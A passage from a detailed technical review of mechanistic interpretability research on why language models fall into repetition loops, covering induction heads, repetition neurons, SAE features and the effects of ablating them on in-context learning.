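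Copy suppression is also one source of self-repair after an ablation. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads took over some of the copying, and the suppressing heads had less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. Removing an induction head could cause similar compensation.

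There is less evidence from other models. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker ones in the Pythia models, and they do not know why such heads develop. The heads may correct for early layers that copy too readily, since most words are more likely to occur again once they have occurred. Or they may keep the model from becoming overconfident. In GPT-2 small, the head reduces overconfidence while most other heads increase it, but this could be a side effect of suppressing bad copies.

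### How induction heads form in training

Induction heads appear suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and found that, in models with more than one layer, prefix-matching scores rose sharply between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the large models, this was perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training. The loss curve has a visible bump at the same point.

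During that window, the models also became better at using the preceding text, as measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (a nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms) and then stayed there. In the Harry Potter passage, the model got better at predicting "leys" in repeated mentions of "The Dursleys". But it got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

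The timing could be a coincidence, or some third development could have caused both changes. To test this, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the preceding token into the vector it uses for matching, which meant induction no longer needed a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then went through the transition too, and two-layer models went through it earlier.

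Ablation gave more direct evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all of the improvement from context came from induction heads. The researchers consider the result only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers. They did not run ablations on the large models, so the claim that induction heads provide most of the benefit from context in those models rests mainly on correlation.

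Whether the heads form depends on the training text. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) considers artificial text in which each token is chosen with fixed probabilities that depend only on the token before it. Such text often has no consistent repeated patterns, so a model does better to learn the probabilities, and no induction head emerges. A two-layer transformer can learn to copy a pair of tokens if the first is always followed by the second within a sequence, much as "Avada" is often followed by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter.

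*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two measures of how useful copying is in a text. Let R_U be 1 when a token has occurred before, and R_B be 1 when the token after it is also the same as last time. Then

frequency = P(R_U)

reliability = P(R_B) / P(R_U)

In the paper's example, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5. The second "Mrs" in "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs Potter" raises the frequency but lowers the reliability, because copying would give the wrong name. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that how often word pairs recur determines whether induction heads form at all.

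Some property of the training data besides the number of repeated pairs also helps induction heads develop. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranks training examples by their estimated influence on induction heads. Adding the highest-ranked examples to the training data affected the heads more than adding control examples with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The comparison also controlled for subject area and the predictability of the text.

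Repetition across the training data has a different effect from repetition within a text. A model that sees the same documents many times can memorise them, and then has less need to copy from the context. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) links this memorisation to the deterioration of structures such as induction heads. According to Vera Zúñiga, the damage to induction heads is disproportionately large but concentrated in a particular range of repetition, so data repeated more often than that can do less harm.

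## Neurons that become more active as a text repeats itself

Attention heads can match a word to its earlier occurrence, but feed-forward neurons also affect whether the model repeats the text that came after it. Some of these neurons become more active once a model's output has begun to loop. Setting their activations to zero prevents some loops, and amplifying them causes new ones. The neurons in late layers also contribute to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, so removing them can damage abilities unrelated to looping.

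### Activity before and after a loop begins

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui studied Gemma-2B, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3 1.8B. They generated each text by sampling the first ten tokens at random and then always choosing the most probable next token. This second step, called greedy decoding, is especially prone to loops. From each model they kept 1,000 looping texts with at least 50 tokens both before and after the repetition began. They then ranked the neurons by their contrast scores, which compare a neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity over the 30 tokens after.

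Only a small number of neurons had a high score. In Gemma-2B, the average activation of the four highest-scoring neurons kept rising after the repetition began. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that these neurons respond when tokens recur and that, as their activity grows, the model starts to treat copying as its task.

The steady climb could partly result from averaging. The repeated phrases differed in length, so 30 tokens might contain three copies of a phrase in one text and less than one in another. If a neuron switched on abruptly at a different point in each text, its average over 1,000 texts would still rise smoothly. Averaging by the number of completed copies, instead of by token, would show whether activity grows with each repeat.

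Many of the texts were also repetitive before the onset. In one, Gemma-2B wrote "I have been using the same method", then wrote the same about an oven and a technique, before it began repeating "I have been using the same everything". For such texts, the score compares a repeated template with an exact repeat. A neuron that responds to the template would be active in both windows and get a low score, so the method may miss it.

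In all four models, the last layer contained the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle neurons detect repeated patterns and the last-layer neurons make the model copy them. They based this on where the neurons were, and did not silence the two groups separately.

### Switching the neurons off and on

Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts with each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the first repeat. This prevented the loop in up to 25% of the texts, more than when they silenced random neurons. In Gemma-2B, the figure rose to 35% when they adjusted how they selected the neurons; windows of 10 or 15 tokens worked best. Because they silenced the neurons so early, the experiment shows that these neurons help loops start, but it gives less evidence about escaping a loop that has run for hundreds of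 tokens.

The researchers' conclusion that these neurons cause roughly 30% of the repetition problem is doubtful. A loop may need several components at once. Removing any one of them would then prevent the loop, and their shares would add up to more than 100%. Other components may also compensate for the silenced neurons.

In one of the successful cases, Gemma-2B was listing parts of a home as one-word questions ("The garage? The driveway?") and kept repeating "The driveway?". Silencing the top 600 repetition neurons made it end the list there and begin an ordinary paragraph. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that some of the neurons copy the template and others copy the word "driveway".

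To check for wider damage, they measured perplexity on English Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Silencing repetition neurons raised it moderately in the three English models, but more than silencing random neurons did. In the Japanese model, it rose sharply even when they silenced few neurons. They take this as a hint that repetition neurons are specific to a language, and that those found in repeating Japanese text have other functions in English. A test on ordinary Japanese text would show whether silencing the same neurons also worsens prediction there.

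Zeroing the repetition neurons prevented fewer loops in Gemma-7B than in the smaller Gemma-2B. In Gemma-7B, most of these neurons were in the last layer.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers took 100 texts per model that did not loop and added 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron from the 51st token onwards. The more neurons they amplified, the more texts looped. Some of the effect may come from general damage, since amplifying random neurons also caused many loops. Perplexity passed 100 when they amplified 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B or 800 in Llama 3.2 3B, at which point the models were predicting normal text very badly.

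One example is hard to explain by damage alone. Gemma-2B had written that a stainless steel drain would "add a touch of class to your kitchen", followed by "Stainless steel sinks are also very durable and easy to clean." Amplification of the neurons began just after the first word of the next sentence. The model finished that sentence the same way with or without amplification, ending again with "your kitchen". The unamplified model then started a new sentence with "It is also very durable", while the amplified model copied the earlier sentence about sinks word for word and then kept alternating between the two sentences.

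The copied sentence appeared before the intervention, so the model was not just repeating text that the intervention had caused it to write. The two outputs diverge after the second "kitchen", where an induction head would promote "Stainless", the word that began the next sentence after the first "kitchen". Amplifying the neurons seems to have shifted the model towards that continuation rather than a new one. Hiraoka and Inui present the example as typical, but they do not count how many of the induced loops copy earlier text.

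### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron can become more active during a loop without influencing the next token. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by ranking neurons by their influence. They used Llama 2 7B to translate between English and German and between English and Chinese, and collected translations that repeated a passage until they reached the limit of 400 tokens. Their method, integrated gradients, gives each neuron the score

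A = w ∫₀¹ f′(αw) dα = f(w) − f(0)

where w is the neuron's actual activation and f(w) is the probability that the model gives to the repeated passage. In practice, they raised the activation from zero to w in 20 steps and added up the effects on the probability. The second equality follows from basic calculus and shows what the score means: it is the probability that the passage would lose if that neuron alone were zero.

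A neuron could also score high because it helps produce the passage, whether or not the passage is a repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, based on the first time the model wrote the passage. They took the top 300 neurons on the repetition score, removed any that were also in the top 300 on the second score, and kept the five highest that remained. *Repetition Neurons* has no such control for the content of the repeated phrase.

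Zeroing these five neurons reduced the number of looping translations by 4% to 28%, depending on the languages. The researchers then kept only the neurons they had found in more than one translation direction, because they assumed that a mechanism for repetition should not depend on the language. Zeroing these neurons reduced looping translations by 19% to 39%, with almost no change in translation quality.

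Loops were already rare, at 0.2% to 1.5% of translations, so the percentage reductions are based on few cases. For German to English, the 39% reduction was a drop from about five loops to three in 2,745 translations. The evidence is better for English to Chinese, where loops fell from about 182 to 147 in 12,444 translations. Five other prompt wordings for the same language pair gave larger reductions, of 47% to 61%. The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

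The two teams worked independently, and their tests complement each other. Hiraoka and Inui started from texts that all looped, so they could measure precisely how often silencing the neurons prevented loops, but not whether it caused loops in other texts. Wang and colleagues counted loops across all translations, so their count would include any new ones. Their method of selecting neurons is more closely tied to the neurons' effect on looping, while Hiraoka and Inui's activation contrast is simpler and needs no gradients. Using both selection methods on one model would show whether the neurons that become most active during loops also contribute most to them.

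### The same neurons in in-context learning

Prompts for in-context learning tasks are repetitive because each example has the same form. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested whether repetition neurons contribute to such tasks. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, 458,752 neurons and 1,024 attention heads. They adapted five tasks from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*.

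In each task, the model sees labelled examples and must label a new item "Foo" if it follows a pattern and "Bar" if it does not. In the first task, "X H X H" is Foo and "Z E W F" is Bar. Two other tasks use different letter patterns. The last two use word pairs, such as a fruit followed by an animal, with unrelated pairs labelled Bar. The labels have no connection to the patterns, so the model can learn the rule only from the examples.

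The researchers identified the repetition neurons from looping texts, as before, rather than from these tasks. They zeroed the 250 highest-scoring neurons in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. Separately, they disabled the 31 attention heads (3%) with the highest prefix-matching scores. Each prompt had ten examples. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall, which is the share of items of one kind that the model labels correctly.

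| Task | Patterned item | Patterned, middle neurons off | Patterned, late neurons off | Patterned, 31 induction heads off | Unpatterned, 31 induction heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | X H X H | −4 | −43 | −77 | +15 |
| Recursion | V D D D | −2 | −56 | −77 | +19 |
| Centre-embedding | X B V B X | −7 | −68 | −75 | +38 |
| Word pairs 1 | grape shark | −2 | −38 | −53 | +3 |
| Word pairs 2 | pumpkin scooter | −5 | −59 | −63 | +18 |

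Silencing early neurons changed recall on patterned items by less than 2 points. Silencing late neurons reduced it by 38 to 68 points, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 60%. Disabling the induction heads reduced recall even more. According to the text, this drop came from removing three heads, but the detailed results give the same figures for 3% of heads. Disabling 1% of heads (ten heads) left recall on patterned letter sequences almost unchanged.

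Disabling the heads made the model worse at recognising patterned items but better at recognising unpatterned ones, so recall on patterned items alone overstates the loss. Because each task has equal numbers of both, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two effects, a drop of 19 to 31 points. This agrees with *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism*, which reports drops of up to about 32% in such tasks, to a level close to guessing.

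Part of the effect is therefore a shift from answering "Foo" to answering "Bar". With only ten heads disabled, the shift was from "Bar" to "Foo". In the first task, disabling ten heads lowered recall by 3 points on patterned items and by 44 on unpatterned ones, which lowered accuracy by 23 points. Disabling 31 heads lowered accuracy by 31 points, so most of the loss had already occurred when recall on patterned items was still close to normal.

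Doan and colleagues also removed the late neurons and the induction heads together. Recall on patterned items then fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. A model that could not recognise the pattern and guessed would still answer "Foo" about half the time, but this one did so less than 10% of the time. Its recall on unpatterned items rose, so it must have been answering "Bar" to many items of both kinds. Repeating the experiment with the labels swapped would show how much of the loss is due to the pattern and how much to the word "Foo".

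The researchers interpret the joint result as a cascade in which induction heads detect the repeated structure and then activate repetition neurons. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this account. But if the neurons got all their information about the pattern from those heads, silencing the neurons as well as disabling the heads should have made little further difference. The extra loss suggests that the neurons also receive information from other components, or affect the choice of label in some other way. Recording the neurons' activity while the heads are disabled would test the cascade directly.

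The layer positions of heads and neurons offer only weak support for it. Hiraoka and Inui compared these positions in three models. In Gemma-2B, both peaks in the number of repetition neurons coincided with peaks in induction heads, but the largest peak was in layer 14 for the heads and layer 18 for the neurons. They found no strong alignment in Pythia or Llama 3.2, where some early peaks in repetition neurons instead matched peaks in duplicate-token heads, which they call self-finding heads.

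### Reducing loops without losing in-context learning

Disabling induction heads to prevent loops also impairs useful copying. To find a better compromise, Doan and colleagues took 100 looping texts and silenced parts of the model from the onset of each loop. Silencing late repetition neurons reduced the number of loops by up to 40%. Disabling 3% of the heads also reduced it sharply, but disabling more made loops common again, and disabling random heads prevented some loops too.

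Silencing the middle neurons also reduced loops in Llama 3.1 8B. It had lowered recall on patterned items by only 2 to 7 points, so the researchers recommend it as a way to limit repetition while preserving in-context learning.

They then tested the model on two ordinary tasks. The first was to classify 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative after seeing five examples. The F1 score was 0.889 for the intact model, 0.896 with the middle neurons silenced and 0.857 with the late ones silenced. The second task was translation into English, measured by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Silencing the middle neurons changed the BLEU score by less than a point, while silencing the late neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points.

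The harm from silencing late neurons may be specific to Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B, the same intervention changed BLEU by −0.8 to +2.9 points. The middle-layer edit also showed little sign of making translations less repetitive. In every translation test with Llama 3.1 8B, the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output fell slightly, whereas less repetition should have raised it.

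The five pattern tasks also cover only one kind of in-context learning, because the correct label always appears in the prompt. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, studied tasks whose answers need not appear there, such as naming a country's capital. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text, but for one they ignored the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. These made up 31.7% of the tokens, and without them training did little to reward copying.

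That model was 66% less accurate than the ordinary one at continuing repeated random tokens. Yet when the examples never contained the answer to the question, it did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the two models clearly differed. A model can therefore learn tasks from examples with much weaker copying. Removing copying from a finished model could have a different effect, because its other components may have come to depend on it. Still, the result suggests that preventing loops may interfere less with in-context learning on tasks whose answers the model cannot copy. Testing the late-layer ablation on such tasks would show whether it does.

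### Which layers detect repetition

In Hiraoka and Inui's first account, neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and neurons in the late layers copy the repeated text. Doan and colleagues argue that their own results contradict this. If the middle neurons were the detectors, silencing them should have prevented the model from recognising patterns, but only silencing the late neurons had a large effect. They conclude that the late neurons play the main part in encoding repeated structure. However, their closing summary still describes detectors in the middle layers and replicators in the last ones, as the first account does.

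The pattern tasks cannot show whether the late neurons recognise the pattern or only copy. To answer "Foo", the model has to recognise the pattern and produce a label that it has seen in the prompt. If the late neurons only copy, silencing them would prevent the second step and lower recall just as much as if they recognised the pattern. Silencing the middle neurons has little effect, which shows that the model can do these tasks without them. The middle neurons could still detect repetition if induction heads also pass the information directly to later layers.

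The word-pair tasks give some reason to think that the late neurons are involved in choosing the label. A pair such as "grape shark" contains no repeated word, whereas "X H X H" repeats two letters. If the late neurons mainly encoded repeated tokens, silencing them should have done more harm in the letter tasks. But the losses overlapped, at 38 and 59 points for word pairs and 43 to 68 points for letters, and all five tasks require the model to choose between the same two labels.

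Researchers could separate recognition from copying by training a probe on the residual stream just before the late layers to distinguish patterned from unpatterned items. If the probe succeeded, the model would have recognised the pattern before the late neurons acted. If silencing the middle neurons then made the probe fail, those neurons would be needed to recognise the pattern at that stage.

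The large number of repetition neurons in the last layer may be partly an effect of how neurons are scored. The contrast score is a difference in raw activation, so a neuron with a wide range can outrank one that responds more reliably but within a narrow range. If last-layer neurons generally have larger activations, more of them will reach the top 0.5%. Dividing each score by the neuron's normal variation would correct for this.

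*Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate protein sequences, and correlated each neuron's activity with a measure of how repetitive the sequence was. Correlation does not depend on the range of a neuron's activity. Most correlations were near zero and no small group of neurons stood out, so the paper describes repetition as spread across many neurons. Proteins differ from ordinary text, but the same measurement on a language model would show whether its few high-scoring neurons are as exceptional as they look.

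The earliest signs of a loop may appear before either group of neurons. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream at matching points in successive copies of a repeated sequence. In the three models compared, layers 0 to 3 stood out on this measure for runaway loops, and layers 9 to 18 for normal output. The current token could partly explain this result, because early layers depend heavily on it and their outputs should be similar wherever the same token recurs. However, requests that called for legitimate repetition gave much the same profile as normal ones, which counts against that explanation. This control is fair only if the repeated sequence filled more than half of the output, because otherwise the method compares neighbouring tokens.

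Zhang and colleagues also intervened in the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which accepts images as well as text. They replaced selected values in a looping run with those from a matched run that did not loop. The share of outputs that looped fell from 100% to 20%, compared with 60% when they replaced the same number of random values. Putting values from the looping run into the normal run disrupted its output but produced no loops, so the early signal contributes to looping but is not enough to cause it. However, the paired prompts differed only in an ending designed to provoke loops, so the replaced values may have carried information about that ending instead of about repetition. In Llama 3.1 8B, Doan and colleagues found that silencing early repetition neurons had almost no effect on loops, which suggests that any early signal there does not depend on those neurons.

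## Learned features that make a model repeat itself

Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons by looking for neurons that become more active during a loop. Yao and colleagues instead amplified SAE features one at a time and kept those that made the output more repetitive. A feature chosen this way affects the model's output, but it doesn't necessarily respond to repetition in the input. The best evidence for features that do both comes from later work on Qwen3 models.

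### Searching for features by amplifying them

Yao and colleagues used GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for which other researchers had released SAEs. The Gemma SAEs have about 16,000 features per layer and the Llama SAEs about 32,000, so the team first narrowed the search to a few layers.

They chose layers by how strongly each one favours "Jack" over "Jackson" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack":

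contribution_ℓ = r_ℓ · (u_Jack − u_Jackson)

where r_ℓ is the residual activation at layer ℓ, and u_Jack and u_Jackson are the directions that raise the scores of the two tokens. The researchers used eight prompts to compare layers. In one, "Work done is energy is energy is", the repetitive answer is "energy" and the alternative is "to". They selected layers 9 and 11 in GPT-2 small, 22 and 24 in Gemma, and 24 and 29 in Llama.

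This measure captures only a layer's direct effect on the final scores, so it mostly misses the effect of an induction head that acts through later layers. In GPT-2 small, the main induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, so the search left out any features in those layers that detect a match with earlier text.

The researchers then amplified each feature in the selected layers to between 1.5 and 2 times its original activation while the model answered questions. They used three sets of questions: enumeration questions, which ask for lists such as types of cheese; academic questions; and everyday questions from a public collection called Natural Questions. They classed a feature as a repetition feature if the output had a repeat score of at least 0.4, a threshold based on their own judgement of 100 pairs of texts.

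Each set of questions yielded 10 to 14 features per layer, and the three sets together yielded 164 different features. Only 30 of these qualified with more than one set, and only 11 with all three. If amplifying a feature reliably caused repetition, the three lists should have overlapped more.

### The repeat score

The score measures how much of a text consists of words that occur more than once:

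R = Σ_(f_i > 1) f_i^w / Σ_i max(f_i, 1)^w

Here f_i is the number of times word i occurs, and w is a weight. In "Jack Jack Jack ran", "Jack" occurs three times and "ran" once. With w = 1, the score is 3/4.

The published scores seem to come from a different calculation than the formula. One of the paper's example answers has 35 words, of which only "the" occurs twice. The formula gives 2/35, about 0.057, but the paper reports 0.029, which is 1/35. Several other examples fit a count that leaves out each word's first occurrence. On that count, "Jack Jack Jack ran" scores 2/4, or 0.5, so the threshold of 0.4 is harder to reach than it would be with the formula.

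Yao and colleagues scored repeated single words rather than repeated sequences of words. They compared the options on 5,500 texts that they had made repetitive, and rejected longer sequences partly because ordinary text scored too low on them. But a measure of loops should give ordinary text a low score. The single-word measure counts a second "the" as a repeat. An answer about the Vatican that did not repeat itself scored 0.16, entirely because of "the", "of" and "is". Llama averaged 0.15 to 0.19 on everyday questions before any intervention, so normal grammar could account for much of that score.

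The threshold can also miss real repetition. A model with an amplified exclamation feature wrote "dear god please help me! I am so confused about this!" twice in a row. The output scored 0.35, and the human evaluation also classed it as not repetitive.

### Effects of amplifying and deactivating the features

In the main experiment, the researchers amplified many of a layer's repetition features together. As a control, they amplified an equal number of randomly chosen features, which they call common features. They also deactivated the repetition features by holding their activations at 0.01. The table shows repeat scores on enumeration questions when they changed all of a layer's repetition features.

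| Model and layer | Unchanged | Common features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
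| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

A few features account for much of the effect. Amplifying the strongest 10% of the repetition features in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, at most about three features, raised the score to 0.55. The effect also extends beyond lists to everyday questions, where amplifying all the repetition features in that layer raised the score from 0.18 to 0.55.

The difference between repetition features and common features comes partly from how the researchers chose them, since every repetition feature had already scored at least 0.4 when amplified. Yao and colleagues drew questions from the same three sets for selection and evaluation, and they do not describe reserving any for evaluation. Some of the tens of thousands of features they tested will have scored well by chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such large increases, but the increases would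 probably be smaller on new questions.

Deactivation is a more independent test because it was not used in the selection. It lowered the scores on enumeration questions in all six layers. On academic and everyday questions, deactivating all the features changed the score by at most 0.03. Yao and colleagues say this is because deactivation can help only when the answers are already repetitive, which is plausible, since an ordinary answer can score 0.16.

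However, the researchers ran no control in which they deactivated common features, and the results vary somewhat. Deactivating the strongest 10% of the features in Gemma's layer 24 raised the score on enumeration questions from 0.29 to 0.36.

A lower score does not always mean a better answer. When asked for names beginning with A, Llama cycled through the same six names and scored 0.62. Yao and colleagues then deactivated ten name-related features in layer 24. The model added "Anna" to the three examples in the question and asked the user to send more. This answer scored 0.13. They say that answer quality was unaffected, but the model had almost stopped listing names. None of the ten features is in their published lists of repetition features for that layer.

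### Comparison with decoding methods

Changing how a program chooses tokens from the model's predictions can also reduce repetition. Besides greedy decoding, the options include beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and chooses the most probable one overall, and top-k and top-p sampling, which choose at random from the more probable tokens. Yao and colleagues compared these four methods with deactivating repetition features, using all three models and all three sets of questions. Deactivation had the lowest or tied for the lowest repeat score in eight of the nine comparisons.

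The paper highlights reductions relative to the most repetitive method, usually beam search. Deactivation's advantage over the best alternative was often small. On enumeration questions, deactivation scored 0.13 in Gemma, against 0.14 for either kind of sampling. In GPT-2 small, it tied with top-k sampling at 0.13. The advantage was larger in Llama, where deactivation scored 0.13 and the best alternative scored 0.19.

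Some of these results are hard to reconcile. Random sampling usually reduces loops, but top-k sampling gave Llama a higher repeat score than greedy decoding on academic questions (0.36 against 0.21). Deactivation scored 0.13 on enumeration questions in all three models, but 0.18 to 0.25 in the main experiment, so some other setting must have differed between the two experiments.

On enumeration questions, deactivating the features raised perplexity in Gemma from about 9 with greedy decoding to about 17, but lowered it in Llama from about 17 to about 10. An increase does not necessarily mean that deactivation damaged the model. If the researchers measured perplexity on the generated text, breaking a loop would raise it, because loops are very predictable.

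### Repetition caused by promoting a topic

None of the 164 features has a label that mentions repetition. The labels of the features that qualified with all three sets of questions include proper names, dates, durations, numerical values and mathematical expressions. Yao and colleagues conclude that names are the most likely to cause repetition. To support this, they would need to know what share of all the features in those layers concern names, since an SAE can have many such features. The labels are also unreliable. One Gemma feature appears in the lists twice, labelled once as athletes' names and achievements and once as modal verbs.

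A simpler explanation for at least some of these features is that steering adds the same vector at every step, whatever the model has just written. If that vector strongly promotes a few tokens, they can become the most probable choice every time. For instance, one of the Gemma features that qualified with all three sets is labeled "phrases related to durations and periods of time". When the researchers amplified it, the model answered a physics question with a long string of "period" and "periods". It scored 0.54, but the feature may only be promoting words for time.

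Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, saw the same failure with features they had not chosen for repetition. Amplifying a hair feature in Gemma 2 moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair, but amplifying it further produced "hair hair hair". Amplifying another feature, which is active on the word "primary", produced "school school school", as if the model were continuing from "primary" again and again.

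Their main finding is that a feature's activity on a text poorly predicts its effect on the output. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the top-ranked of those tokens after a neutral prompt ("In my experience,").

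Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. All six layers that Yao and colleagues searched are in the last third of their models. If the other two models are like Gemma 2, the search covered the layers where features mostly promote tokens and are least likely to detect patterns in the input.

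These two scores would not identify a general repetition feature, because such a feature would not promote a fixed set of tokens. But the features that are active during repetition may likewise not be the ones that cause it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the correlation between a feature's activity and a behaviour is not, on its own, the best way to choose features for steering.

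Promoting topic words does not explain every case. When Yao and colleagues amplified a feature labelled for names mentioned in a speaking context, the model repeated the question "Can an object have a negative distance traveled?" several times, although the question contains no names. The feature may promote copying, or amplifying it may have disturbed the model enough to start a loop, as amplifying random neurons did in Hiraoka and Inui's experiments.

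A stricter control could help decide between these explanations. Yao and colleagues amplified common features with the same coefficient as the repetition features, but one coefficient can change the model's predictions by very different amounts depending on the feature. Researchers could instead amplify the common features until they changed the predictions as much as the repetition features did. If only the repetition features then made the model copy earlier text, general disturbance would be an unlikely cause.

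### Features that respond to repeated text

Yao and colleagues did not test whether their features respond to repetition. They could have done so with the 5,500 repetitive texts and the original answers, but they used this material only to choose the repeat score. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* therefore overstates their work when it cites it as evidence of directions that "explicitly encode" repetition.

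Other researchers have found features that do seem to respond to repeated text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, just before the layers that Yao and colleagues searched. Its strongest activations are mostly on series of dates, chapter numbers, punctuation, chess notation and repeated phrases. When it is active on randomly chosen texts, there is usually no obvious connection to repetition. The evidence comes from reading examples, which cannot show whether the feature makes the model repeat anything.

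*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes more specific features, whose weights promote the token that completes a repeated pair. One promotes the token "board". It is inactive the first time a word comes before "board", but active when that word occurs again. The researchers identified 586 features that were probably related to induction and tested each for this pattern. The pattern held in more than 60% of cases for 450 of them, compared with 3 features in a control group.

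A model could therefore handle repetition with many features for particular tokens instead of one general feature. Some of the features that Yao and colleagues found may be token-specific. The label of one in GPT-2 small mentions the name "Jack", and one in Llama is labeled "the name 'John' in various contexts". If the Llama feature is inactive before the first "John" in a text and active before later ones, it responds to a repeated context. If it is equally active each time, it probably represents the name.

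Some features may also be more general. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found small groups of features that recur across in-context learning tasks with different vocabulary and formats. None of them was among the features selected for facts about cities and countries. The paper suggests the recurring features may support induction-like behaviour, but they could also represent something else the tasks have in common.

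Attribution graphs trace how tokens and features contribute to a particular prediction, so they could show how detecting repetition affects what a model predicts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) built one for the word "Wait", which a reasoning model often uses when it begins to reconsider its answer. Most of the support for predicting "Wait" came from features that promote such words. Some came directly from earlier words of the same kind, which is consistent with induction. The graph covers one prediction in one response.

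A graph of a loop would also need to show why an attention head attended to the earlier occurrence. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for explaining attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them. The method could show which features at the current word and the earlier one cause the match in a loop.

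### Features that both detect and cause repetition

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, come closest to testing both claims on the same features. They collected responses in which a model had begun to repeat itself endlessly. For every repeated token, they calculated the change in each feature's activation:

Δ_i = f_i(last occurrence) − f_i(first occurrence)

They selected the features with the largest increases. Because each comparison uses the same token, a feature that responds only to certain words should score near zero. Such features are common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the highest-ranked results in several searches for reasoning features. For 30% to 78% of these features, depending on the model, layer and texts, 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activation.

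In Qwen3 8B, the selected features became much more active around the start of a loop and stayed active, but they remained near zero in non-repetitive responses. Deng and colleagues then induced repetition by amplifying the features on normal prompts, and reduced it by suppressing them on prompts that tended to cause loops.

The same features were also active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question, although the researchers had expected harmless repetition to involve different features. So the features seem to respond to repetition in general, and an alarm based on them would also go off when the model was copying correctly.

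A feature that tracks predictability rather than repetition would also be selected, because the last occurrence of a token in a loop is much more predictable than the first. The researchers plotted the activity of a random feature for comparison, but they do not report amplifying or suppressing random features, so it is unclear how much of the steering effect is specific to the selected features.

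Testing the features on repeated random tokens and on the alphabet would show whether they respond to repetition or to predictability. Researchers could also amplify a feature in new texts, but only to the levels it reaches in natural repetition. If the feature causes repetition, the model should then copy whatever came earlier in each text, and do so more often than when researchers amplify other features that change its predictions by the same amount. Suppressing the feature should prevent copying in texts that were not used to select it.

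Deng and colleagues also used the features in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question and learns from their scores. In every group of answers, they generated one with the repetition features amplified, so that the model would learn to avoid loops that it rarely produced on its own. They decided against training the model to suppress the features, because that could have damaged its ability to repeat text when asked.

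The training reduced the share of endlessly repetitive responses to a very low level in all three Qwen3 models tested, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly. The tests used about 10,000 prompts that had been kept out of training. Compared with their scores before the training, the models scored 2.3 to 5.8 points higher on multilingual mathematics and 0.7 to 2.1 points lower on following instructions.

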